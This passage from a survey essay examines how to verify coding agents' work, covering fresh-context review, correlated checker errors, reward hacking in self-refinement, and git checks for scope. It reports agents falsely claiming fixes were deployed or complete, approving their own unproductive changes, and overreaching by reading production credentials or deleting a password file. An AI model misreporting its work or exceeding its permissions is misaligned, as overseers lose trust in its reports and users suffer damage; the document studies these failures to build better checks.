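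Some of the gain may come from the user's request rather than the reasoning, since the log contains the request and the reviewers with only the diff received no separate description of the task. A fairer comparison would have given both groups the request. The study also measures only how many known problems the reviewers raised, not how many false alarms they raised or whether they would have accepted the work.

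An agent's reasoning can help a reviewer that treats it as a set of claims to test. In one case, an agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. The agent wrote that its new code would still call those functions. The reviewer tested this by registering a function that always returned 999, and got 1 because the new code had skipped the function. A reviewer that accepted the agent's statement as an explanation would have had less reason to run this test.

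### Long sessions

Two findings about long inputs suggest that a model would check its work less well at the end of a long session. Liu and colleagues (2024), cited by Song, found that models use information in the middle of a long input less than information at either end. Hong and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models and found that performance fell as the input grew. Song estimates that a session that produces an artifact often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while a fresh review needs about 5,000.

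Neither finding is about checking finished work. The experiments on the blind spot and self-attribution bias used short conversations, so length can't explain their results, and they can't show how much worse the problem becomes in a long conversation. None of these studies isolated the effect of length, which would have required adding irrelevant material around the work while keeping the work and its place in the conversation the same.

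Luo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Reviewers who had the full log opened only about 10% of its text. Removing the tool calls and their output, which left only the messages between user and agent, raised mean recall from 25.87% to 29.03%. Mean recall reached 30.35% with another method, in which the reviewer first turned the log into a list of specific questions, each linked to the relevant events. Reviewers seem to benefit from a shorter or better organised record. But they were searching a saved log, which is different from working at the end of a long conversation.

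### Cross-Context Review and its correction

Song's single-author preprint directly compares reviews in old and new sessions. Song has since withdrawn some of its claims, and the figures here are from the corrected version.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in total, such as a business-day calculator that counted Saturdays. The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions. A program matched the reviewer's findings to the planted errors by location and wording.

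| Review | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session (Cross-Context Review) | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |
| Single self-review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7, 28.6, excluded |
| Fresh session with the original prompt | The prompt and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
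| Second self-review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |

The fresh session did statistically significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not than a single self-review (p = 0.26). Its lead over a fresh session that also saw the original prompt fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking was the same in every run, but Song had tested only the first run for that version. Song later re-examined the records and found that the fresh session had come first only in that run.

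Song also excluded the third run of the single self-review. The session that managed the experiment had copied the reviewers' findings into files without keeping the raw output for any run. For the third run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. The run had an unusually low F1 of 19.4%. With it included, all three comparisons would have been significant, so the claim that a fresh session beats one self-review depends on including the run with the least reliable records.

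The conditions also differed in language, with the self-reviews in Korean and the fresh reviews in English. Reviewing in English may have helped the model, but the matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some matches in the English reviews. Song says the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Song ran several reviews of the paper's own draft in fresh sessions. One found 15 errors, and a later one found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. The first published version still attributed figures to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Finding that error required opening the cited paper, which a new session doesn't do unless it has access to the source and a reason to check.

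### Reviewing the same work again

The result that still held after the correction is that a second self-review in the same session reported about as many problems per artifact as a single one (5.5 against 5.6), but fewer of them were real (1.1 against 1.4). Song concludes that any second review should come from a fresh session.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion because the comparison changes both the session and the number of reviews. The fresh reviewer looked only once. In a follow-up with the same 30 artifacts, *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) found that repeating a review lowered the score even when every review had its own fresh session. A single fresh review had an F1 of 0.376, while two fresh reviews with their findings combined had 0.263. These scores are higher than in the original experiment because Song had changed the matching program.

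The second fresh review raised the average number of errors found from 2.64 to 3.10 of the five in each artifact, but false alarms rose from 5.23 to 9.70. Song's explanation is that the reviewer has already found the easy errors and reports speculative ones when asked for more. Repetition may therefore account for some of the poor result in the old session, but how much is unclear because, unlike the repeated fresh reviews, the second self-review didn't produce more findings.

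When the reviewer could ask questions and read the author's answers, F1 was 0.303, still below that of a single review. In a pilot, some reviewers began to criticise the answers instead of the artifact. Song then told them to focus on the artifact, but this reduced the average number of false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5.

Song advises reviewing once, or running several reviews independently and keeping only the findings that most of them share. Three reviews with a majority vote reached an F1 of 0.393, only slightly better than one review, and Song reports no test of that difference. F1 also weights false alarms in a way that may not suit every user. For example, someone releasing payment software might accept several extra false alarms to find one more real error.

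### Why the two results can both be true

Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work less accurately in the session that produced it, but Song found no reliable advantage for a fresh session over one self-review. Differences between the two experiments could explain their different results.

The most important difference is probably the source of the errors. Khullar and colleagues used patches that had failed because of the model's mistakes. Song deliberately planted errors in finished artifacts, so they didn't follow from the reasoning in the production history. If anything, that history could have helped a reviewer notice that the code no longer matched the original plan. Self-attribution bias is strongest on work the model has just generated, and planted errors are a poor test of it.

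It's also unclear whether Song's self-reviewers saw the artifact as their own earlier turn. Song ran all the reviews through a tool that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, but doesn't explain how the self-reviewers received the production history. If the history arrived as text in a user message, the condition that triggered the bias in the other study was missing.

The tasks also differed. GPT-5 had to rate failing patches lower than passing ones, while Song's reviewers had to identify particular errors precisely enough for a program to match them. A model can correctly rate a patch as bad without finding the fault, and it can also find a fault and then treat it as acceptable.

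Finally, Song's experiment was too noisy to detect a small advantage. The fresh session's F1 ranged from 23.7% to 37.2% across runs, and it beat a single self-review by an average of 1.5 points. With a p-value of 0.26, the data do not establish a difference between the two methods, but they also do not show that the methods perform equally well.

A more direct test would use a long agent session that contains the agent's own mistakes and compare verdicts given in that session and in a new one, with and without the log. Until someone runs that test, the self-attribution result is the best reason to use a fresh context, which requires one extra session.

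A verifier can still need the original request, even though Song's fresh reviewers scored lower when they saw it. Many of the errors planted in that study, such as wrong facts and contradictions, were visible in the artifact alone. In the CSV example, a verifier without the request could notice that the export code looks odd, but it could not know that the billing folder was off limits.

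## What a checker misses when it shares the generator's model or incentives

A verifier running in a fresh session doesn't see the generator's conversation, but if it uses the same model, it has the same training. If that training led the generator to misread the request, it can lead the verifier to misread it the same way. In the CSV example, the generator may have looked at the orders page only at desktop width, where the button fits. A fresh session of the same model, asked whether the page has an "Export CSV" button, may well open the page at the same width and confirm that it does.

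A verifier can also share the generator's incentives, meaning what each is trained, prompted or scored to achieve. If closing the task counts as success for both, neither has much incentive to keep it open.

### How often two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose two checkers each miss a fraction m of all faults. If their misses are independent, both miss m × m of them, so two checkers that each miss 30% would together miss only 9%. If they tend to miss the same faults, the combined figure is higher. With r as the correlation between their misses:

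share that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each checker gets a score of 1 for each fault it misses and 0 for each fault it finds. The average product of the two checkers' scores is the share of faults that both miss. Subtracting m² from that share gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by m(1 − m), the variance of each checker's scores, gives r.

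| Correlation r | Faults both miss (m = 0.3) | Share of the first checker's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At r = 0.5, the second checker finds half as many of the remaining faults as it would if the misses were independent, and at r = 1 it finds none of them.

Checkers' misses can be correlated even when the checkers use different models, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half the faults are easy and each checker misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 50%. Each checker then misses 30% of all faults. Even if their misses are independent on each individual fault, both checkers miss 13% of all faults, a correlation of about 0.19. Switching to a different model can remove shared habits, but it doesn't make the hard faults easier to find.

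### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, a 1970s method in which separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. The system runs them all and takes the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with the method again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

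Multi-version programming is attractive because, if the versions fail independently, the chance that several fail on the same input is tiny. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults.

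The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than expected, and some inputs made eight fail at once. According to a passage quoted on Jack Ganssle's blog, the researchers' statistical test rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

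Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on difficult problems, such as handling boundary conditions, even when they work separately. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". An ambiguous specification is a less likely explanation for the shared mistakes, because the researchers had rewritten theirs after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Users rarely revise their requests to coding agents this way, so verifiers that read the same vague request have another reason to make the same mistakes.

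The experiment doesn't show that a second version is useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says the hypothesis concerned one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Knight and Leveson also counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differed. A system that compares outputs could still detect that difference. The Airbus A310 used two programs for its slat and flap control and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Two verifiers can be used similarly, with the work going to a person when they disagree, but this gives no protection when both accept the same bad work.

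### Shared errors between language models

Language models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of the overlap had an obvious cause, such as one model being built on another. But two models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong.

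More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, so the strongest outside model available as a verifier may also be the one whose remaining mistakes most resemble the generator's.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a legal test. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models can lower a vote's accuracy, but so can correlated errors. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

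These studies measure how models answer questions, not how they check someone else's work. A verifier can sometimes find a fault by running the code, without knowing the right answer. So the results apply most directly when a verifier has to rely on its own knowledge or reading of the request.

### Reviewing with a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested outside reviewers on the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from the Cross-Context Review study. The experiment had ten review conditions with 90 sessions each. Four conditions used the generator's own model, Claude Opus 4.6, and reused reviews from the earlier study. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request.

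No outside model had a significantly higher F1 score than a fresh session of the generator's model. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for the fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, no better than the 27.1% for a self-review in the old session.

The advantage appeared when Song combined the findings of two reviews. None of the reviewers in these pairs saw the original request.

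| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two fresh sessions of the generator's model | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One fresh session of the generator's model and one of GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two sessions of GPT-5.4, on the 29 artifacts with no failed session | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| The mixed pair, on the same 29 artifacts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair's 14-point lead over two same-model reviews is statistically significant (95% CI 6.7 to 22.0, p = 0.006), but its 4.1-point lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews is not (95% CI −2.1 to 10.3, p = 0.184). The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using a different model and how much from using a more capable one. Capability could explain much of it, because a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two same-model reviews combined.

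The counts also allow a rough estimate of r. The same-model reviewer missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65, or 43.3% of the total. With independent misses, the figure would have been 35.9%. When two checkers have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes:

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Two models from different developers have a correlation of about 0.31. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points, from 56.7% to 58.0%.

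The size of the advantage depends on which sessions Song paired. The three runs of the same-model review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published comparison uses one of the better combinations. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The ranges don't overlap, but the pairs reuse the same few runs. The doubts about the earlier study's records and about the matching of English reviews to Korean error descriptions apply here too.

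The best reviewer may also depend on the type of work. On code, the fresh session of the generator's model had the highest F1, at 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On technical documents, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and the fresh session scored 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance. Outside models also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. A keyword search identified 187 such cases among their 1,995 false alarms, most of them claims that a feature or tool used by the generator did not exist.

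Planted errors are a poor test of shared misreadings for the same reason they are a poor test of self-attribution bias. If a reviewer found a mistake the generator had made by itself, the scoring program counted it as a false alarm, even though sharing a model should do the most harm on these mistakes.

Song also checked an older public dataset, ReaLMistake, in which GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B had made the errors themselves. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised the share of faulty responses caught by only 0.5 percentage points (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). The models date from early 2024 or before, and each reviewer only had to say whether a response contained an error, so this result doesn't overturn the main comparison, though it doesn't support it either.

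### A same-model verifier that worked

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system, also called QED, in which some agents write proofs for unsolved mathematical problems and others check them. In early attempts, the same model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls, and the verifier often missed subtle flaws. The authors attribute this to the two agents' shared reasoning tendencies, but they give no error rate for these attempts and no comparison with another model.

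The redesigned verifier in the finished system sees the original problem and the proof, but not the prover's working. It begins with structural checks, such as whether each cited theorem exists and is stated accurately in the proof. It reviews the proof step by step only if the proof passes these checks.

One of the structural checks looks for changes to the problem. The prover sometimes altered the problem slightly, for instance by adding an assumption or proving only a special case, so a valid proof could still fail to answer the original question. The verifier therefore compares the original problem, word by word, with the statement the proof establishes, and any discrepancy is an automatic failure.

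In the main test of this verifier, GPT-5.5 was both prover and verifier. As verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17. QED can also combine models from several developers, but in all five of its successful projects, the prover and verifier for a given problem ran on the same model. So a same-model verifier can be useful when it has a separate context and a demanding procedure.

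Seventeen is a small number, however. If 16% of the proofs that the verifier accepts were wrong, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of finding no errors in 17 of them. The experts also didn't systematically review the 197 rejected proofs, so the false-rejection rate is unknown. Because An and colleagues did not run the old and new verifiers on the same proofs, the improvement could have come from the procedure, better models or both.

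### Who may declare the task finished

The turn ends when the generator messages the user, so the generator determines when the work is done unless the harness assigns that to something else.

In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 published recipes for running coding agents in repeated cycles. A single agent did everything in 78% of them, one agent did the work and another checked it in 18%, and a manager directed helpers in 4%. But a single agent doesn't always rely on its own judgment to approve its work, since the main check in 70% of the recipes was a fixed rule or a deterministic test. Only 11 of the 50 relied mainly on a model's judgment, and most of those used a separate checker or critic. Macedo was the only person who classified the recipes, and they all came from one public catalogue, so the shares may not hold elsewhere.

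Macedo argues that the agent that makes something should not be the one that approves it. A recipe should also name the ways a run can end, such as success, blocked, stalled or out of budget, and should never count an error or an exhausted budget as success. If an agent can only report "done" or keep working, it has an incentive to report "done" when it runs out of ideas.

Moving the decision to another model may not be enough if the generator still supplies all the evidence. Macedo describes a `/goal` command that lets an agent work until a fast model judges that the work meets a stopping condition. That model bases its decision on what the agent has shown in the transcript. In the CSV example, it would see a passing test run, but the transcript might not show that the tests ran in the wrong copy of the repository.

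### Scores that rise when quality does not

Another incentive problem arises when the generator revises its work to raise the verifier's score. This can lead to *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Reward hacking usually comes up in training, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He et al., 2024) found it within a single conversation, with no change to the model.

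Researchers gave a model 23 college application essays to improve. One instance acted as author and another as judge, each with its own instructions. The judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10 against a written rubric, and the author revised it. They repeated this five times for each essay. The researchers then hired 23 people with backgrounds in the humanities to score the essays against the same rubric. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

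When GPT-3.5 was both the generator and the judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the final round. The judge and the human readers agreed consistently only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, human readers saw improvement that either stopped after one revision or reversed. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but by a smaller margin, and human scores rose in the later rounds.

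The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per setting, the study could have missed a smaller gap.

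Macedo cites this experiment to support using a different model as the judge, but Pan and colleagues never tested one. They did test a separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw one essay at a time and had no part in the revisions, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Sharing a model was therefore not enough to inflate the scores. The results better support keeping the final verifier out of the revision process, although they concern essays and two models that are now old.

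### An evaluator outside the agent's session

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) propose a design in which the agent can review its own work but cannot close a cycle. A separately scheduled program closes the cycle after reading evidence such as databases, version history or web analytics. If it finds no progress, it writes a rejection file that the agent must read at the start of the next cycle.

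Park and Choi tested part of this design in a small experiment. An agent edited a signup website to increase signups. Simulated users visited the site, and a program calculated the number of signups from four features of the pages, such as the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent could not reach this program over the network or read its records. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, each of which decided whether to keep the agent's latest change. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

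The site averaged 33.3 signups at the start. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes did not improve anything.

| Evaluator | Evidence it used | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Real improvements rejected | Average final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | Its own account | 56% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A separate, stronger model | The agent's summary, the files, the diff and past verdicts | 44% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
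| The outside evaluator | The measured change in signups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

In the first run that relied on the agent's own verdict, three sensible changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise, an email field and a testimonial, which are common ways to improve a signup page. It claimed each would help, but signups fell to 91. The agent accepted all six changes.

The separate model was more critical, but it could not know how these users would respond. It approved a redesigned page as cleaner and easier to use, and signups fell by 23. It also rejected changes that would have increased signups. To see whether the model was a poor judge, Park and Choi gave it a second task with five visible requirements, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. It made no mistakes on this task, while half the changes the agent accepted by its own verdict brought no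 improvement. Separation helped when the files contained the answer, but not when the answer depended on how users would respond.

The outside evaluator's error rates are zero by definition, because it accepted a change only if signups rose, and the experiment defined improvement the same way. This rule also partly explains its high final total, since it could never keep a change that lowered signups. The informative results are the error rates of the other two evaluators.

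The experiment also did not isolate the effect of giving one evaluator sole authority, because all three could accept or reject changes and differed mainly in their evidence. In an earlier version, rejected changes stayed on the site, and the final number of signups did not distinguish the three evaluators. This suggests that a correct verdict has little effect on the result if the harness doesn't act on it.

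Park and Choi call the study a pilot. It used one agent model, and simulated users who responded instantly and without random variation. The designers also chose how much each page feature mattered, which affects how often a plausible change fails. Park and Choi therefore claim only that the gap exists, not that its size will carry over to other settings. They changed their main measure after drafting the plan. The draft counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. All three evaluators would have scored 0% by that definition, because the bad changes they accepted had reduced signups.

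The work began with a real web service, where an agent ran for six weeks and judged its own cycles. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After the operators gave the decision to an outside evaluator, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This is a single case without a control group.

An outside evaluator can also have the wrong target. In one cycle, the agent removed the email verification step and the signup count rose by 7. The separate model rejected the change because it would let in unverified signups. The experiment recorded this as the rejection of a real improvement, though a shop owner might well have agreed with the model.

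### A verifier measured by throughput

A verifier has an incentive to accept bad work if its operators judge it by how much work it accepts. Macedo proposes measuring agent loops by "cost per accepted change", meaning the money or tokens spent divided by the number of changes that pass verification. This is more informative than total spending because it reveals when an agent uses a large budget and produces nothing acceptable. But Macedo reports no experiment with it, and it is a poor target for the verifier, which could lower it by accepting bad work.

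Suppose an agent produces ten changes for $100 and only five meet the request. If the verifier accepts only those five, each accepted change costs $20. If it accepts all ten, the cost per accepted change drops to $10, which looks twice as good even though half the accepted changes are faulty. Operators create the same pressure if they tune the verifier's instructions until this cost falls, since loosening the instructions is the easiest way to lower it.

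Rewarding a verifier for the number of problems it reports would push it towards false rejections instead. A safer measure uses evidence that the verifier doesn't control. For example, a person could check a random sample of accepted and rejected changes, and the operators could count the errors in each group. In the CSV example, the edited billing file would count as a false acceptance.

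## Deterministic checks on working directory, scope and diff

A test result is evidence only about the files the test ran on. Before counting a result, a verifier has to establish which repository, copy, branch and version it concerns. In the CSV example, the tests passed in a copy of the repository that lacked the new export code. A program can detect this mismatch by comparing a few recorded values. It can also list the files the agent changed and compare them with what the request allows.

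### Recording where the work happens

Coding agents usually work in repositories managed by git, a version-control program. The folder that holds the files is the *working copy*. A *commit* is a snapshot of the files that git tracks, identified by a hash, a string that git computes from the snapshot and its history. A *branch* is a name that points to the newest commit in a line of work. A *remote* is another copy of the repository, usually on a server such as GitHub.

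Before the generator starts, the harness should record the expected folder, the output of `git status` and the hash of the starting commit (START below), and keep them where the generator can't edit them. When the generator stops, the verifier runs these commands:

| Command | What it prints | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` | The top folder of the current working copy | It matches the recorded folder |
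| `git remote -v` | The addresses this copy fetches from and pushes to | They belong to the repository in the request |
| `git branch --show-current` | The name of the current branch | It is the branch that should hold the work |
| `git rev-parse HEAD` | The hash of the current commit | It matches the commit in the work report |
| `git merge-base --is-ancestor START HEAD` | Nothing, but it exits without an error if START is in the current commit's history | The agent built on the right version and did not rewrite its history |
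| `git status --porcelain --untracked-files=all` | Uncommitted changes, and new files that git doesn't track yet | Every difference from the earlier status belongs to the task |

The verifier needs the earlier status because the user may have left unfinished edits in the folder, which it would otherwise attribute to the agent. Git doesn't record who made an uncommitted edit, so if the user keeps working during the session, the agent needs its own working copy.

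If the agent creates a file and forgets to commit it, the untracked file is missing for everyone else, even though everything works in the agent's folder. The verifier in Vercel's *Verify in fresh context*, a tutorial on building a team of coding agents, would notice this because it downloads the pushed branch into a separate sandbox and reruns the checks there.

Comparing commits is not always enough. If the agent in the CSV example had not committed its work, `git rev-parse HEAD` could print the same hash in both copies of the repository, even though they are in different folders. The harness therefore needs to record the folder, the commit and any uncommitted changes each time a test runs, as well as at the end.

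An early check can also prevent a lot of wasted work. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed without an error message, and the agent took the empty output as success. It built every page in the wrong folder and found out only at step 23, when git reported that the folder was not a repository. Comparing the current folder with the expected one at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

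Mistakes of this kind are common. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven models, most of them from 2025, and traced 30.7% of the decisive errors to an unverified assumption about the task or the environment, though many of those assumptions had nothing to do with folders. Tang and colleagues found agents committing to the wrong branch, deploying the wrong page to a live site and running their checks against the wrong target.

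### A successful push to the wrong repository

In case r6748 from Yang and colleagues, an agent's merged changes passed 225 tests, but the agent pushed them to the wrong repository. It pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a *fork*, a contributor's own copy of the main repository on the server.

The user objected that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent inspected it and pushed again under the expected branch name, but the pull request did not change. The agent eventually found that both pushes had gone to the wrong place, added the fork as a remote and pushed the merge commit there. A last check showed that the pull request pointed to that commit and could be merged.

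A verifier could easily have repeated the agent's mistake. The push had succeeded, so if the verifier had asked the same remote for the new branch, it would have found the right commit in the wrong repository. The destination has to come from the pull request itself. On GitHub, this command does that:

`git ls-remote ADDRESS refs/pull/NUMBER/head`

The verifier can run `git ls-remote` with the main repository's address and the pull request's ref. The command contacts the server and prints the hash of the newest commit in the pull request, whichever repository its branch is in. If that hash differs from that of the commit the agent tested, the agent has not delivered the work. The verifier should query the server because git's local record of a remote branch can be out of date.

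### A healthy deployment of an older commit

In case r4587, an agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for an older commit, and the old process was still running. A health check usually shows only that some version of the service is responding.

To check such a claim, the verifier needs the commit hash of the running build. Git can't supply it, so the developers have to include it in the build, for example on a page that displays the current version. The verifier can then run:

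`git merge-base --is-ancestor FIX DEPLOYED`

The command exits without an error if the commit FIX is in the history of the commit DEPLOYED. This is better than requiring the two hashes to match, since someone may have deployed a later commit that includes the fix. The same command would have exposed the false claim in case r4055 that a fix was "already on that PR", since the PR had merged before the fix existed.

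The command can also reject valid work. Some teams combine all the commits of a pull request into one when they merge it. The new commit contains the same changes but has a different hash, so git no longer finds the original commit in the history. In that case, the verifier has to compare file contents instead.

### Scope as three sets of files

Once the verifier knows that it has the right copy and commit, it can check what changed. Let D be the set of files that the agent changed, A the set of files that it was allowed to change, and R the set of files that any correct solution has to change. Then:

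overreach = D ∖ A (files changed without permission)

missing work = R ∖ D (required files left unchanged)

The sign ∖ means "minus", so D ∖ A contains every file in D that is not in A. If either result contains a file, the work fails the scope check.

Two commands produce D. `git diff --name-only --no-renames START` lists the tracked files that differ from the starting commit, whether or not the agent has committed the changes. `git ls-files --others --exclude-standard` adds untracked files, except those git is set to ignore. If the agent merged other people's work during the task, as in r6748, the first command also lists their changes. `git diff --name-only --no-renames main...HEAD` avoids this by comparing the committed work with the last commit it shares with `main`.

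A and R have to come from the request. The CSV request forbids changes to one folder, so A is everything else in the repository. R is harder to write because it requires knowing where the solution belongs. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted a dropdown list of domains. The agent updated a form and the backend, the build passed, and it reported "All changes are in place". But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries inline still used text boxes. R would have exposed the gap only if someone had known about those controls and they were in a file the agent hadn't touched. When nobody knows the code well enough, it is safer to keep R short and test the behaviour.

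Some files need their own rules. A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, and it normally changes when the agent adds a package. The verifier can allow this change if the list of packages also changed, and flag it otherwise. For generated files, such as code that a tool produces from a database description, the verifier can run the tool again in a clean copy and check that the output matches. A mismatch may mean that the agent edited the file directly, and the next run of the tool would erase that edit.

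A check can miss renames because git detects them by default and `git diff --name-only` prints only the new path. If an agent moved a file out of the billing folder, the list would show only its new path, with nothing in billing. The option `--no-renames` makes git report the move as a deletion and an addition, so the old path also appears in D.

Git also can't show changes to files that it ignores or that lie outside the repository. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to tidy up a folder and deleted the temporary files along with `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of production passwords. Developers often tell git to ignore such files to keep passwords out of the repository, and then no git diff would list the deletion. To cover these files, the harness can take a checksum (a short value computed from a file's contents) of every file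 in the sandbox before and after the run. For databases and cloud services, it needs their logs.

### What a list of files can't decide

An agent can overreach inside a file it was right to edit. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to migrate a database to a new structure. All four combinations of agent and model in their example opened a settings file containing production credentials and copied the live database address into the migration script. The script was both allowed and required, so D ∖ A and R ∖ D would both be empty. Reading the settings file also leaves no trace in a diff. *Overeager Coding Agents* therefore defines overreach by actions instead of files. An unauthorised action counts if it changes anything or reads something the test designers marked as sensitive. Checking for such reads requires a log of the agent's commands and tool calls.

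Unneeded rewriting is a milder form of the same problem. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, asked models to repair short Python functions. One function needed only a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation and other handling that nobody had requested. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests, and a file-level rule would treat them as equal. `git diff --numstat START`, which prints the number of added and deleted lines in each file, would show the difference in size. A large number is a reason for a closer look, but some small requests need large changes.

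A verifier can flag edits from working fixes if its list of allowed edits is too narrow. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) compared agents' successful bug fixes with the developers' own. Of 14,591 blocks of code the agents changed, 2,607 (18%) were outside every function the developer had changed. A verifier that used the developer's patch as its allowed list would flag all 2,607, even though they came from fixes that passed the tests.

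Many of those blocks were necessary. The researchers removed them one at a time and reran the tests, and the published figures imply that the tests failed for about 38% of the 2,607. Roughly a thousand blocks were therefore part of a working solution that differed from the developer's. Using a list of allowed files would cause fewer false rejections than using a list of functions, but writing A from a guess about the solution still risks them. It is safer to take A from the limits that the user stated, and to send other surprising files to a reviewer without failing the work.

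### How much agents change beyond the request

Measurements of excess changes vary because researchers define "excess" differently. Counting lines makes agents look worst. Goel and colleagues studied 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. But most of the extra edits were to tests (61%) or documentation (13%), and the ratio outside test files was 1.09.

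The researchers then checked whether the code was needed. They split each patch into blocks, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. A block counted as needed if the tests failed without it:

necessity = needed code blocks ÷ all code blocks

On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed by this measure, compared with 86.4% in a developer's patch. The result depends heavily on the tests. When a block also counted as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, agents scored 4.5 percentage points worse than developers. It is therefore unclear whether agents write more unnecessary code than people do.

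It does show that the unneeded code is rarely harmless. Of the unneeded blocks that could be probed further, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by raising or hiding an error on certain inputs. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or reproducing the problem, so a rule that looks for leftover debugging scripts and print statements would miss almost all of them. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

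In experiments with planted bugs, the smallest correct repair is known in advance, which makes excess easier to measure. Zhu and colleagues introduced one or two small faults into each of 400 functions and measured how far each model's repair went beyond undoing them. For a repaired function M, the faulty function C and the correct original G:

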